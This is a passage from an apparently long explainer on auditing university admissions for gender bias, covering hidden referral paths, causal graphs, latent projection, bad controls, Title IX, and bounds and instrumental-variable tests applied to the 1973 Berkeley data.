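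The difference between girls and boys is statistically significant in the official figures but not in the tested sample. Aperribai and colleagues infer that testing everyone could narrow the gender gap. They may be right, but the tested sample is less than a fiftieth of the size, which could be enough to explain the loss of significance. With only 112 pupils above the cutoff, chance could also explain why the girls' rate was 78% of the boys' in the sample, compared with 62% in the official figures. The two rows also describe different selections, because the tested schools had volunteered and the cutoff was 120, lower than the 130 that many programmes use. Still, the test scores don't clearly show a gap as large as the one in the official figures.

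An unequal referral rate matters only to the extent that a referral changes what happens next, and this effect may also differ by gender. *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2026) studied about 3,500 disadvantaged pupils in a large Florida district with universal screening, comparing those whose IQ scores fell just above the cutoff of 116 with those just below it. For boys, a place in the programme raised from 46% to 74% the share who finished high school on time and went on to college within a year. For girls, the share rose from 74% to 79%, an increase that could be due to chance.

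So a missed referral probably harmed boys near the cutoff more than it harmed girls, at least by this measure. Card and colleagues attribute the difference to the boys' lower engagement with school. They add that IQ testing seems better at finding able but disengaged boys than grades or teachers' recommendations alone. If so, referrals based on classroom behaviour could put some boys at a disadvantage too. An auditor who assumed that hidden referrals always favour males would not look for this.

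### Professors' replies to prospective doctoral students

In Florida and Spain, girls and boys may have differed in ways that the tests didn't capture. *What Happens Before?* (Milkman, Akinola and Chugh, 2015) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by making the students otherwise identical. In spring 2010, the researchers emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities. Each professor got one message from a fictitious student who planned to apply for a doctorate and asked for ten minutes to talk about research opportunities. The messages differed only in the student's name, which signalled a gender and one of five racial or ethnic groups, and in whether the meeting would be that day or a week later. About 67% of the professors replied within a week.

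The paper's main comparison is between White men and all the other students combined. When students asked to meet the following week, White men got more replies in most fields. In business, professors ignored the others 2.2 times as often as they ignored White men. This result mixes gender with race, however, because White women are only one of the nine groups being compared with White men. To isolate gender, it is better to compare White women with White men:

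| Professor's field | White women's reply rate minus White men's, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Business | −14.5 | 8.1 |
| Health sciences | −11.6 | 19.7 |
| Natural and physical sciences, mathematics | −8.5 | 2.1 |
| Human services | −7.3 | 7.8 |
| Life sciences | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| Humanities | −4.7 | 3.7 |
| Engineering and computer science | −4.6 | 3.7 |
| Fine arts | −1.9 | 1.5 |
| Education | +0.9 | 6.0 |
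| Social sciences | +1.3 | 4.3 |

These estimates are for meetings a week away and adjust for the professors' characteristics. Only the gap in the natural sciences and mathematics is clearly distinguishable from zero. The gap in business is larger, but its statistical significance is borderline, and there is essentially no gap in education and the social sciences. Each comparison relies on four names, two for White women and two for White men, so professors' reactions to a single name could shift the results.

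The other groups give little support to a general preference for men. The next table shows how much lower each group's odds of a reply were than White men's, where the odds are the chance of a reply divided by the chance of no reply. The figures come from a model of the same requests that also takes account of pay in the professor's field and the type of university:

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
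| White | (comparison group) | 13% lower |
| Black | 30% lower | 29% lower |
| Hispanic | 33% lower | 6% lower |
| Indian | 49% lower | 37% lower |
| Chinese | 45% lower | 48% lower |

The figures for White and Hispanic women are too close to zero to count as evidence of a gap. Black women fared about as well as Black men, and the estimates for Hispanic and Indian women are better than those for men in the same groups. Most of the headline result therefore reflects race, and an auditor who cited it as proof that professors ignore women would be misreading it.

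The gap for White women varied with the type of university and the timing of the request. At private universities their odds of a reply were about 39% lower than White men's, while at public universities there was almost no difference. Their disadvantage was about 7 points smaller when they asked to meet the same day. Women got no measurable benefit from writing to a female professor, and they fared no better in fields with more women on the faculty. A university therefore can't assume that hiring more women will even out its professors' responses.

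#### From a reply to a referral

A reply to an email comes earlier than a referral, before the student has applied, and a professor may answer a student without ever mentioning them to anyone. But a professor can hardly recommend a student they have refused to meet. If gender affects who gets a meeting, it can affect who gets a referral, even if professors judge everyone they meet by the same standard. Milkman and colleagues found no further bias among the professors who replied, who were as willing to meet women and minority students as White men.

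Suppose professors at the invented university reply to 67% of men and 58.5% of women, the gap found in the natural sciences, and later refer half of the students they answer. They would then refer 33.5% of the men and about 29% of the women. If a referral adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a place, men's admission rate would be only 1.7 points higher than women's, too small a difference for the auditor to distinguish from chance. Referral rates of 40% for men and 10% for women would require professors to treat them very differently after meeting them, or men to know many more professors to begin with.

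Since the names were assigned at random, students' abilities can't explain the gaps. However, the experiment didn't test how professors treat students they have taught for years, who are probably the ones they refer most often. A professor who knows a student's work has less need to go by a name, but long acquaintance also gives more room for favouritism. The emails are from 2010, and attitudes in some fields may have changed since.

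### Who notices whom, and who asks

Classroom surveys provide some evidence on people who already know each other. *Males Under-Estimate Academic Performance of Their Female Peers in Undergraduate Biology Classrooms* reports 11 surveys in which biology students named the classmates they thought knew the material well. With grades and outspokenness controlled for, men favoured other men by the equivalent of 0.765 grade points on a four-point scale. An outspoken woman would need an average of nearly 3.8 for men to name her as often as an outspoken man with an average of 3.0. Women favoured other women by only 0.04 points.

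If professors behaved like these students, the referral gap would depend heavily on the referrer's gender and would be wide in departments where most professors are men. Milkman and colleagues' finding that male and female professors responded alike to women counts against this. But answering an email mostly requires a willingness to spend ten minutes, whereas naming a strong classmate requires a judgement of ability, as a referral does. However, undergraduates have less experience than professors in judging academic work, and nothing depended on whom they named.

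A referral gap can also arise even if the people who refer are unbiased. Many referrals begin with a request, and students who think highly of their own work may be more willing to make one. In *Exploring bias in mechanical engineering students' perceptions of classmates*, students could name themselves as highly knowledgeable. Across two versions of a course, 20 of 62 men and 8 of 55 women did so. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.092), and naming oneself in a survey is easier than asking a professor for a referral.

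Suppose the invented university's professors grant every request for a referral, but 40% of the men ask and only 10% of the women do. The causal graph still has an arrow from gender to referral, and the gap in admissions is the same as if the professors had preferred men. The remedy would be different, because telling professors to treat requests equally would change nothing, while inviting every student to ask might help. Milkman and colleagues' experiment could not have detected a difference in how often men and women ask, since every fictitious student sent the same request.

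## Why different processes can produce the same admissions table

The admissions figures are the same whether women ask for fewer referrals or professors grant them fewer. An auditor with only the admissions file cannot even tell that referrals were involved.

Take the committee that decides on grades and referrals alone. Its file yields this table:

| Grades | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
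| Low | 130 of 500 (26%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| High | 280 of 500 (56%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

### Three processes, one table

At least three processes would produce these figures. In the referral process described so far, professors refer 40% of the men and 10% of the women, and a referral adds 40 percentage points to an applicant's chance of admission.

In the penalty process, nobody refers anyone, and the committee marks women down. With G as 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, the chance of admission is

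P(Y = 1 | X, G) = 0.14 + 0.3X + 0.12G,

so a woman's chance is 12 points lower than that of a man with the same grades.

The qualification process also has no referrals, and the committee ignores gender. But it considers something relevant that the file omits, such as a summer of work in a research laboratory. At either grade, 40% of the men and 10% of the women have this experience, which adds 40 points.

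With more applicants, the auditor could estimate the four admission rates more precisely but still couldn't tell the three processes apart, because all three have the same four rates. An effect is identifiable if enough data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. Here the total effect of gender, 12 points, is identifiable as long as nothing influences both gender and admission, but the part of it that runs through referrals is not.

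Mixtures of the processes can also produce the table, including some in which the committee favours women. Suppose a referral adds 60 points instead of 40, and high grades still add 30. Without a referral, a man with low grades has a 2% chance of admission and a woman with low grades has an 8% chance. Men with low grades then get in at a rate of 2% + 0.4 × 60% = 26%, and women with low grades at a rate of 8% + 0.1 × 60% = 14%. An auditor who attributed this 12-point gap to the committee's prejudice would conclude that the committee favours men, when it actually favours women.

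The processes produce different results when somebody changes the system. The next table gives the overall admission rates of men and women after three reforms, assuming that a committee unable to see gender would treat everyone as it used to treat men.

| Reform | Referral process | Penalty process | Qualification process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% and 29% | 41% and 29% | 41% and 29% |
| Hide gender from the committee | 41% and 29% | 41% and 41% | 41% and 29% |
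| Ban referrals | 25% and 25% | 41% and 29% | 41% and 29% |
| Help women gain laboratory experience as often as men | 41% and 29% | 41% and 29% | 41% and 41% |

Even a fuller file might not show which process produced the table. Suppose the auditor found an unlabelled column of ones and zeros that recorded the hidden variable for each applicant. The auditor could rule out the penalty process, because men and women with the same grade and the same entry would have equal chances of admission. But the column would look the same whether it recorded referrals or laboratory experience, so the auditor would have to ask somebody what it meant.

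### A theorem about observational criteria

Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prove a general result of this kind for software that predicts an outcome, such as whether a student will succeed. They call a fairness test observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the protected trait, the features, the true outcome and the prediction. Comparisons of overall rates and conditional gaps are both observational. The theorem assumes that the analyst has already decided which variables are resolving, that is, acceptable routes for gender's influence. Even then, no observational test can in general determine whether the best possible predictor also discriminates through other paths.

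The proof needs only two causal graphs that generate the same distribution but require different verdicts. Hardt, Price and Srebro published such a pair in 2016, and Kilbertus and colleagues later interpreted it causally. In this example, gender is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the file holds two scores, V and W.

In one graph, gender influences V, and V alone determines a student's chance of success. W is V minus the gender code. In the other graph, gender influences success directly, so that 88% of men and 12% of women succeed. W is a noisy test of success, centred on +1 for students who succeed and −1 for those who don't. V is W plus the gender code. The first graph uses the same distribution of V that the second produces.

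In both graphs, a student's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−2V)), so the best predictor ranks students by V. In the first graph, every student with a V of 1 has an 88% chance. In the second, a man with a V of 1 has a test score of 0, which is uninformative, so his chance is the men's base rate of 88%. A woman with a V of 1 has a test score of 2, which raises her chance from the women's base rate of 12% to 88%.

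If V is resolving, the first graph has no unresolved discrimination, because gender reaches the prediction only through V. The second graph does have unresolved discrimination, because the predictor adds gender to the test score and gender reaches the prediction by paths that bypass V. Every number in the file still has the same distribution in both cases.

The words "in general" matter because the second graph relies on a coincidence. In that graph, gender directly influences success, but the numbers balance exactly, so the two are unrelated among students with equal V. Researchers often assume that such balances don't occur. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, the data would distinguish the two graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact balances arise naturally when people design predictors. The theorem covers a case in which the file is complete. The example of the invented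 university doesn't depend on an exact balance, because a hidden referral leaves room for any combination of influences that adds up to 12 points.

A causal graph can show which process produced the data, which the distribution alone cannot, but only if the graph is correct. Kilbertus (2021) warns in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that a classifier can pass a causal test on the assumed graph and still be unfair in use because the graph omits an unmeasured common cause.

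Experiments would rule out many graphs, but they would not settle how many individual decisions depended on gender. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), nobody can test whether equations with unobserved causes are correct without making other untestable assumptions. Suppose an experimenter varied the gender shown to the committee in the penalty process and found that, at low grades, it admitted 26% of applicants shown as men and 14% of those shown as women. Being a woman might have changed the decision for only 12 in every 100 women with low grades, if the 14 admitted as women would also have been admitted as men. It might instead have changed the decision for 40 in 100, if the committee would have rejected those 14 as men.

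### Removing a hidden variable from a graph

Latent projection turns a graph with hidden variables into one that contains only recorded variables. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017) defines it for any number of hidden variables, and *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets* (Taeb, Guo and Henckel, 2025) gives the rules for a single one. The projection keeps the arrows among the recorded variables and deletes the hidden variable. It replaces each chain through the hidden variable with an arrow from the start of the chain to its end. If the hidden variable influenced two recorded variables, the projection joins them with a two-headed link, which stands for an unrecorded common cause.

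In the referral process, G → R → Y becomes G → Y. The chain through laboratory experience also becomes G → Y, and the penalty process already had that arrow, so all three graphs reduce to the same one, with arrows into admission from grades and from gender. The arrow from gender represents every route from gender to admission that the file omits, and a committee's prejudice is only one of them.

The projection preserves everything that a test of independence could have found. Richardson and colleagues show that two recorded variables are separated in the projected graph exactly when they are separated in the original graph, whichever other recorded variables the analyst holds fixed.

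#### When the referral also affects the rating

Suppose professors call before the committee rates applicants, and the committee considers the calls both when it rates applicants and when it decides whom to admit. A referral raises the chance of a strong rating from 40% to 80%. An applicant with an ordinary rating and no referral has a 10% chance of a place. A strong rating adds 30 percentage points, a referral adds 40, and grades have no effect. The referral influences both the rating (S) and the decision (Y), so removing it from the graph leaves a two-headed arrow between them, in addition to the arrow S → Y and the arrows from gender to both.

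| Committee's rating | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 62.9% | 47.3% | 15.6 |
| Ordinary | 17.3% | 11.4% | 5.8 |

The effect of gender that bypasses the rating is 0.3 × 40 = 12 points, which matches neither gap. The usual weighted average of the gaps, with the women's ratings as weights, gives 10.1 points. The rating's effect also looks larger than it is. The admission rate is 45.6 points higher for men rated strong than for men rated ordinary, but the rating adds only 30 of those points. The rest comes from referrals, which 57% of the men rated strong have, compared with 18% of the men rated ordinary. The auditor can tell from the two-headed link that both errors are possible, but not how large they are.

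Hidden variables sometimes leave a detectable pattern in the recorded data. One of Richardson and colleagues' examples can be adapted to admissions. Suppose gender influences a first rating and an interview score, the rating influences the score, and the score influences admission. An unrecorded talent, equally common in men and women, influences the first rating and admission. No two of the four recorded variables are independent, whatever the auditor holds fixed, but these assumptions still lead to a testable prediction. Among applicants of one gender with the same interview score, the auditor can find the admission rate at each first rating, then average these rates, weighting each by the share of all applicants of that gender who received that rating. The average must be the same for men and women.

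A difference would show that the graph is wrong. The prediction depends on gender having no influence on the hidden variable. If that variable is a referral that men get more often, projection adds an arrow from gender to admission and the prediction no longer holds. A failed test would give the auditor a reason to look for another path, but it would not show whether that path ran through professors or through the committee's own prejudice.

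### Missing confounders and missing mediators

How an auditor should handle a variable missing from a file depends on its place in the causal graph, although people often call any such variable an "omitted variable".

Talent for research confounds the link between referral and admission. Suppose half of all applicants have it, and professors refer 50% of them and 10% of the others. Talent adds 20 percentage points to the chance of admission and a referral adds 40. Referred applicants are then admitted 49.5 points more often than unreferred ones. The gap exceeds 40 points because 83% of referred applicants are talented, compared with 36% of unreferred ones. An auditor who measured talent and compared equally talented applicants would find the correct 40 points.

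The referral mediates the effect of gender on admission. If the auditor obtained a list of referrals and compared men and women with the same grades and referral status, the gap would fall from 12 points to zero. But the 12-point gap was already an unbiased estimate of the total effect, and adjusting for referrals removes the effect the auditor wanted to measure.

This is the included-variable bias that *Griggs* illustrates, and economists call such a variable a bad control. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses the term for any variable that moves the estimate away from the effect of interest when it is added to a regression.

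### The omitted-variable defence and the bad-control objection

The qualification process gives some support to a university's defence that its file lacks a legitimate factor. Gaebler and colleagues studied 34,871 felony arrests in a large American county, where prosecutors charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women. Adjusting for the recorded facts of each case reduced the gap to 2.5 percentage points. Their data lacked forensic evidence, among other things, which might have changed the figure again.

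To explain away the 12-point gap, a missing factor must influence admissions decisions and be more common among men than among women with the same grades. Its effect on decisions and the difference in how common it is must together be large enough to produce the gap. Sensitivity analysis is used to work out how large they would have to be. The factor must also be an acceptable reason for admitting someone, and a summer in a laboratory may meet this condition even if a referral does not.

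Omitting a factor from an analysis can also hide discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues simulated prosecutors who discriminated against Black suspects and relied partly on police reports. In the simulation, Black people were less likely than white people to have been seen dealing in drugs, and the reports partly reflected this. Leaving the reports out of the analysis made the prosecutors' discrimination look smaller than it was. Without the reports, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 30% of runs, compared with 94% to 96% with them. Each run began with 100,000 simulated people, so a shortage of data did not cause the error.

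The argument is harder to settle when the university discloses the referrals and asks the auditor to control for them. The auditor objects that the referral is a bad control. The university replies that if the auditor leaves it out, he or she will blame committee members who treated equally referred applicants alike.

Separating successive decisions, as Gaebler and colleagues do, helps resolve this problem. They argue that to measure discrimination in one decision, an auditor must observe every factor that directly influences it, but needn't know what caused those factors. An audit of the committee must therefore hold the referral fixed, which gives a gap of zero, while an audit of the whole process must let the referral vary, which gives a gap of 12 points.

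The two sides are measuring different effects, so an audit report that gives one number should state where the process starts. There is no natural starting point. An auditor could go back further, to the decisions about which students get to work in a professor's laboratory, and the total effect measured from the referral onwards would then be the effect of only a late stage.

The university could also reply that a professor's referral carries information about merit. Jung and colleagues describe a compromise by Ian Ayres for such mixed variables, which is to include the variable but cap its influence at a justifiable level. Suppose students' later results justified a 10-point advantage for referred applicants instead of the 40 points they receive. The 30-point difference in referral rates would then justify 3 points of the gap and leave 9 unexplained. Jung and colleagues consider such caps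 difficult to determine and defend. Nobody could do this calculation at a university that keeps no record of referrals.

### Whether the referral path is the university's discrimination

The committee in the referral process follows a rule that ignores gender, and the men it favours owe their advantage to the people who make the referrals. Whether the university has discriminated depends partly on which causal paths from gender to the decision need justification. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view, which treats every such path as a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. They contrast this with a benevolent view, which accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy, a variable that someone has singled out as suspect.

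For recorded variables, the two attitudes often lead to similar conclusions after some debate. They differ sharply for a hidden referral, because nobody can justify or object to a variable they don't know about. A sceptic would treat the unexplained 12 points as discrimination until the university accounted for them, while a benevolent auditor would have no objection. The sceptical default seems better when the university controls the records, since under the benevolent one the university would benefit from not keeping them.

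One argument for holding the university responsible is that it chose to let referrals count and could stop. Another is that women lose as many places as they would if a committee marked them down. Loftus and colleagues add that it seems unfair for people to do better or worse because of things they could not influence. At Berkeley, women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into, but they argue that the outcome may still be unfair because upbringing and a shortage of role models helped shape those choices. A student has some say over which department to apply to, but much less over whether a professor thinks of her when a colleague calls.

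On the other side, the committee gives a woman's referral the same weight as a man's. The university doesn't employ the schoolteachers or donors who refer applicants, and it can't supervise whom they praise. If men ask for referrals more often, professors who grant every request have treated everyone alike. Social differences also affect grades, so a university that had to answer for every such difference among its applicants could hardly use grades either.

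These points are more convincing for outsiders' recommendations than for calls from the university's own professors. Even with outsiders, the university decides how much weight to give a recommendation. The case against the university is therefore strongest when the referrer is on its staff and it gives the referral more weight than its predictive value justifies.

#### American law

Jung and colleagues (2019) describe two main doctrines of discrimination in American law. One of them, disparate treatment, concerns intent. The Constitution's equal protection clause forbids government bodies, including public universities, from acting with a discriminatory purpose. A committee that deliberately marked women down would be a clear example. In the referral process, a claimant would have to look for such a purpose among the professors. Statistics alone seldom win a constitutional claim of this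 kind. Courts typically also want documents, such as an acknowledgement of the motive, and an unrecorded phone call doesn't leave any.

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the motive behind it. This doctrine fits the referral process much better, but it comes from statutes and applies only in certain areas. Jung and colleagues give employment and housing as examples. Some states, including Illinois and California, have passed broader laws.

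According to PolicyRisk, Title IX, the 1972 federal law against sex discrimination in education, covers admissions to vocational, professional, graduate and public undergraduate institutions. The law firm Archer Law cites the provision that exempts private undergraduate colleges, in a comment on a federal investigation that began in May 2026 into Smith College, a private women's college. If the invented university were a private college choosing undergraduates, Title IX would not forbid its committee from openly marking women down or acting on professors' calls. A medical school or doctoral programme would not be exempt.

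Some private colleges may be using this freedom. *Examining the Private Undergraduate Admission Exemption to Title IX’s Prohibition* analysed institutional data from 2019 and 2022 and found advantages for men more often at highly selective private colleges. At both public and private institutions, men tended to have higher admission rates where women made up a larger share of applicants. These patterns are consistent with a deliberate effort to balance the sexes, stronger applications from the men who apply, or unrecorded referrals.

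## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when causes are missing

Admissions data may limit the size of an effect even when they can't determine it exactly. Bounds give the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the stated assumptions. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a missing cause would have to be to change an audit's conclusion. The results can depend heavily on what the auditor assumes about the missing cause, as the long argument over Berkeley's 1973 admissions shows.

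### The Berkeley data

For autumn 1973, Berkeley's graduate departments decided on 12,763 applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. They admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), calculated that women received 277 fewer places than they would have if men and women had been admitted at the same rate, a shortfall far too large to attribute to chance.

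Bickel and colleagues then looked for the departments responsible. Sixteen of the 101 had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 26 women in all, and six admitted significantly fewer men, a shortfall of 64. The overall gap came from where people applied. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and in general they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. When the expected number of women was calculated for each department and then totaled, women had received 60 more places than expected. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a thousand.

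Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which drew over a third of all applicants:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
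| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had applied to these departments in the same proportions, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have been admitted.

Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole" and blamed the gap on earlier schooling and upbringing. But they found that over the five years to 1973, one department admitted 16 fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 29%, and another admitted 40 fewer, or 7%. Both results would be unlikely by chance, even allowing for the number of departments examined. In most departments that favoured women, the committees seemed to be trying to make up for a long-standing shortage of women.

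### Kruskal's objection

The comparison within departments assumes that men and women who apply in the same field are alike in everything that legitimately matters for admission. Bickel and colleagues state this assumption and concede that in its broadest sense it is false, because women had less preparation in mathematics.

The statistician William Kruskal raised a different difficulty in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. If an unrecorded factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in, comparing men and women within a department can give the wrong answer. His example was an applicant's state of residence. Bhadane and colleagues, who recount the exchange, suggest field-specific technical skills as another. They know of no later work on the Berkeley case that addresses the objection when the factor is unrecorded.

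A hypothetical example shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose 600 men and 600 women apply to two departments, and half of each group are state residents. Both departments admit 70% of resident men and 30% of nonresident men. They discriminate against women by admitting them at rates 10 percentage points lower, which are 60% for residents and 20% for nonresidents.

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
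|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 300 residents, 100 others | 240 of 400 (60%) | 200 residents | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| History | 200 others | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 residents, 300 others | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Both | 300 residents, 300 others | 300 of 600 (50%) | 300 residents, 300 others | 240 of 600 (40%) |

Without the residence figures, this table looks much like Berkeley's. It shows a 10-point gap overall and none in either department. Yet the departments' discrimination accounts for all 10 points, because without it they would admit half of each gender.

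The comparison fails because gender and residence both influence the choice of department, which makes department a collider. In each department, the share of residents is 25 points higher among women than men. Residence adds 40 points, so it gives the women an advantage of 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, exactly enough to hide the penalty.

A referral could also influence both where a student applies and whether the student is admitted. For example, a professor might urge a student to apply to a friend's department and then telephone the friend. Nobody can tell from data on only sex, department and decision whether anything like this happened at Berkeley.

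### What the data allow once a hidden cause is possible

Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the Berkeley data using a causal graph that allows for Kruskal's objection. The graph has arrows from sex to department, from sex to admission and from department to admission, and a two-headed link between department and admission that stands for any unrecorded common cause. They rule out arrows that run backwards in time, hidden causes that sex shares with the other variables, and biased selection of people into the data.

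This graph can also represent a referral that men get more often. Latent projection, the rule for removing hidden variables from a graph, makes the referral part of the arrow from sex to admission. If the referral also influences the choice of department, it becomes part of the arrow from sex to department and of the two-headed link as well. The "direct effect" of sex in this analysis therefore includes any effect of referrals on admission that does not go through the choice of department.

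#### Bounds on the direct effect

The aim is to bound the controlled direct effect, which is the difference that gender would make to admission if everybody applied to the same department. In the six-department data, 11% of the women applied to department C and were admitted, 21% applied there and were rejected, and the other 68% applied elsewhere. C might have admitted all or none of those who applied elsewhere, so if every woman had applied to C, its admission rate for women would have been between 11% and 79%. By the same reasoning, its rate for men would have been between 4% and 92%.

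Subtracting the men's rate from the women's gives the extremes. At worst, being a woman lowers an applicant's chance at C by 81 points, and at best it raises it by 74. In general, with D for the department and the effect measured as a change from man to woman, so that negative values mean a disadvantage for women, the bounds are

lowest value = P(D = d, Y = 1 | G = w) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | G = m) − 1

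highest value = 1 − P(D = d, Y = 0 | G = w) − P(D = d, Y = 1 | G = m).

Cai and colleagues published the same bounds in 2008. The upper and lower bounds differ by 2 minus the sum of the share of women and the share of men who chose the department, so the bounds are very wide for a department that few people choose.

#### The instrumental-variable inequality

If gender has no direct effect, zero must lie within the bounds for every department. That requires

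P(D = d, Y = 1 | G = w) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | G = m) ≤ 1,

and the same with the genders swapped. Judea Pearl published this condition in 1995 for a different purpose. An instrumental variable is one that influences a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. If gender affected admission only through the choice of department, it would be an instrument for department.

The limit is 1 because, without a direct effect, department C would treat any given applicant the same way as a man or as a woman. Some share of applicants would get into C if they applied, and this share is the same for both genders because gender is unrelated to the hidden causes. The fraction of all women who applied to C and got in cannot exceed that share, and the fraction of all men who applied to C and were rejected cannot exceed the remaining share. The two shares add up to 1, so the sum of the two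 fractions cannot exceed 1.

Bhadane and colleagues prove that, with two sexes and two possible decisions, any data that satisfy the inequality could have come from a process with no direct effect of sex on admission. They also show that three definitions of fairness lead to the same test: that the graph has no arrow from sex to admission, that the controlled direct effect is zero in every department, and that changing an applicant's sex would never change the decision.

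#### The verdict on Berkeley

To allow for chance, Bhadane and colleagues ran a Bayesian test on the six-department data that come with the statistics software R. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* describes these data as covering 4,526 applicants. The researchers first treated all possible frequencies of the 24 combinations of sex, department and decision as equally likely, then updated this assumption with the data and drew a million sets of frequencies from the result. None violated the inequality, which puts the probability that Berkeley's process satisfies it above 99.999%. Changing the starting assumption over a wide range made no difference.

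They conclude that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from these data. A violation of the test would have shown a direct effect of sex, provided the graph was right. The figures passed, so processes with and without a direct effect could both have produced them. The chemistry and history departments, for example, pass the test even though they mark down every woman who applies.

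### When the test can fail

A test that a process passes is evidence of fairness only if an unfair process might have failed it. Suppose a department draws a share q of the men and the same share q of the women, and admits a fraction a of its men and b of its women. If men have the advantage, the inequality fails when

qa + q(1 − b) > 1, which is the same as a − b > 1/q − 1.

The gap in admission rates must therefore exceed 1/q − 1 before the test can detect anything:

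| Share of each gender that applies to the department | Gap in admission rates needed to fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 100 points, which is impossible |
| 60% | more than 67 points |
| 75% | more than 33 points |
| 90% | more than 11 points |

When the shares of men and women differ, the sum in the inequality can be at most the two shares added together. It reaches that value if the department admits everyone of one gender and rejects everyone of the other. The six Berkeley departments come nowhere near 1:

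| Department | Share of men who applied there | Share of women who applied there | Highest sum that any decisions could produce | Highest sum in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.7% | 5.9% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| B | 20.8% | 1.4% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| C | 12.1% | 32.3% | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| D | 15.5% | 20.4% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| E | 7.1% | 21.4% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| F | 13.9% | 18.6% | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Berkeley would still have passed the test if every department had admitted all its male applicants and rejected all its female applicants. The million draws would have given the same result whatever the committees decided, because the applicants were spread over six departments. Data on all 101 departments would make the test weaker still, since each department would have a smaller share of the applicants.

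Bhadane and colleagues also tested records of 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which awarded honours to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women between 2011 and 2021. The gap remains within academic fields. An analyst who assumed that no hidden factor influenced both field and honours would call the process unfair. When Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such a factor, they again found no violation in a million draws and called the question undecidable.

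Here too, the data were almost certain to pass the test, because the records divide the students among six fields. Men with honours in any one field make up at most 6.57% of all the men, so to push the sum above 1, more than 93% of the women would have to be in that field without honours. In the other direction, more than 96% of the men would have to be in one field.

"Undecidable" describes the Berkeley data well, but the word could suggest that a careful test came close to a decision. An auditor planning to use the inequality should first add up the application shares for each department. If no department's shares sum to more than 1, the auditor doesn't need to look at the decisions.

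### The bounds applied to a rating

The same formulas work for any recorded mediator. At the invented university where the referral raises the committee's rating, 56% of the men and 44% of the women get a strong rating, and the committee admits 70% of them whatever their gender. Of all the women, 30.8% are rated strong and admitted and 13.2% are rated strong and rejected. For the men the figures are 39.2% and 16.8%. The bounds on the effect of being a woman, among people given a strong rating, are

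0.308 + 0.168 − 1 = −0.524 and 1 − 0.132 − 0.392 = 0.476.

The true value is zero, but the bounds range from a 52-point penalty to a 48-point advantage. The test also has no power with this rating, because the shares of men and women rated strong add up to exactly 1. A committee could admit every man rated strong, reject every woman rated strong, and still pass.

An auditor could get a precise answer by assuming that the rating and the decision have no hidden common cause. The estimated direct effect would then be zero, which is correct, but it would leave out the 7-point gap in admissions because that gap runs through the rating. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the rating itself is tainted.

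Department choice at Berkeley raises the same problem. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that some less competitive departments, such as engineering, may have been unwelcoming to women. Women who stayed away for that reason would appear in the data as applicants to other departments, and the university would bear some of the blame for the effect of gender through department choice, which the direct effect leaves out.

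#### No bounds worth having on an unrecorded path

An auditor who suspects referrals would rather bound the effect that runs through them. The committee that bases its decisions on grades and referrals admits 41% of men and 29% of women. The natural indirect effect is the change in the women's admission rate if they had the referrals they would have got as men. With no data on referrals and no assumptions about them, the women's rate after that change could be anything from 0% to 100%. The effect therefore lies between −29 and +71 percentage points, and the auditor has learned nothing beyond the women's actual admission rate.

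Recent work on bounds for separate paths doesn't remove this obstacle. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) bound the share of people whom a treatment harms through each route. They note that a benefit through one route can offset harm through another, so each route can harm some people even when nobody is worse off overall. But their method needs a recorded mediator and assumes that no hidden cause influences both the mediator and the outcome.

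### Bounds by sampling

The bounds above have short formulas because the graph has only three variables. For larger graphs, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses random sampling to find the range.

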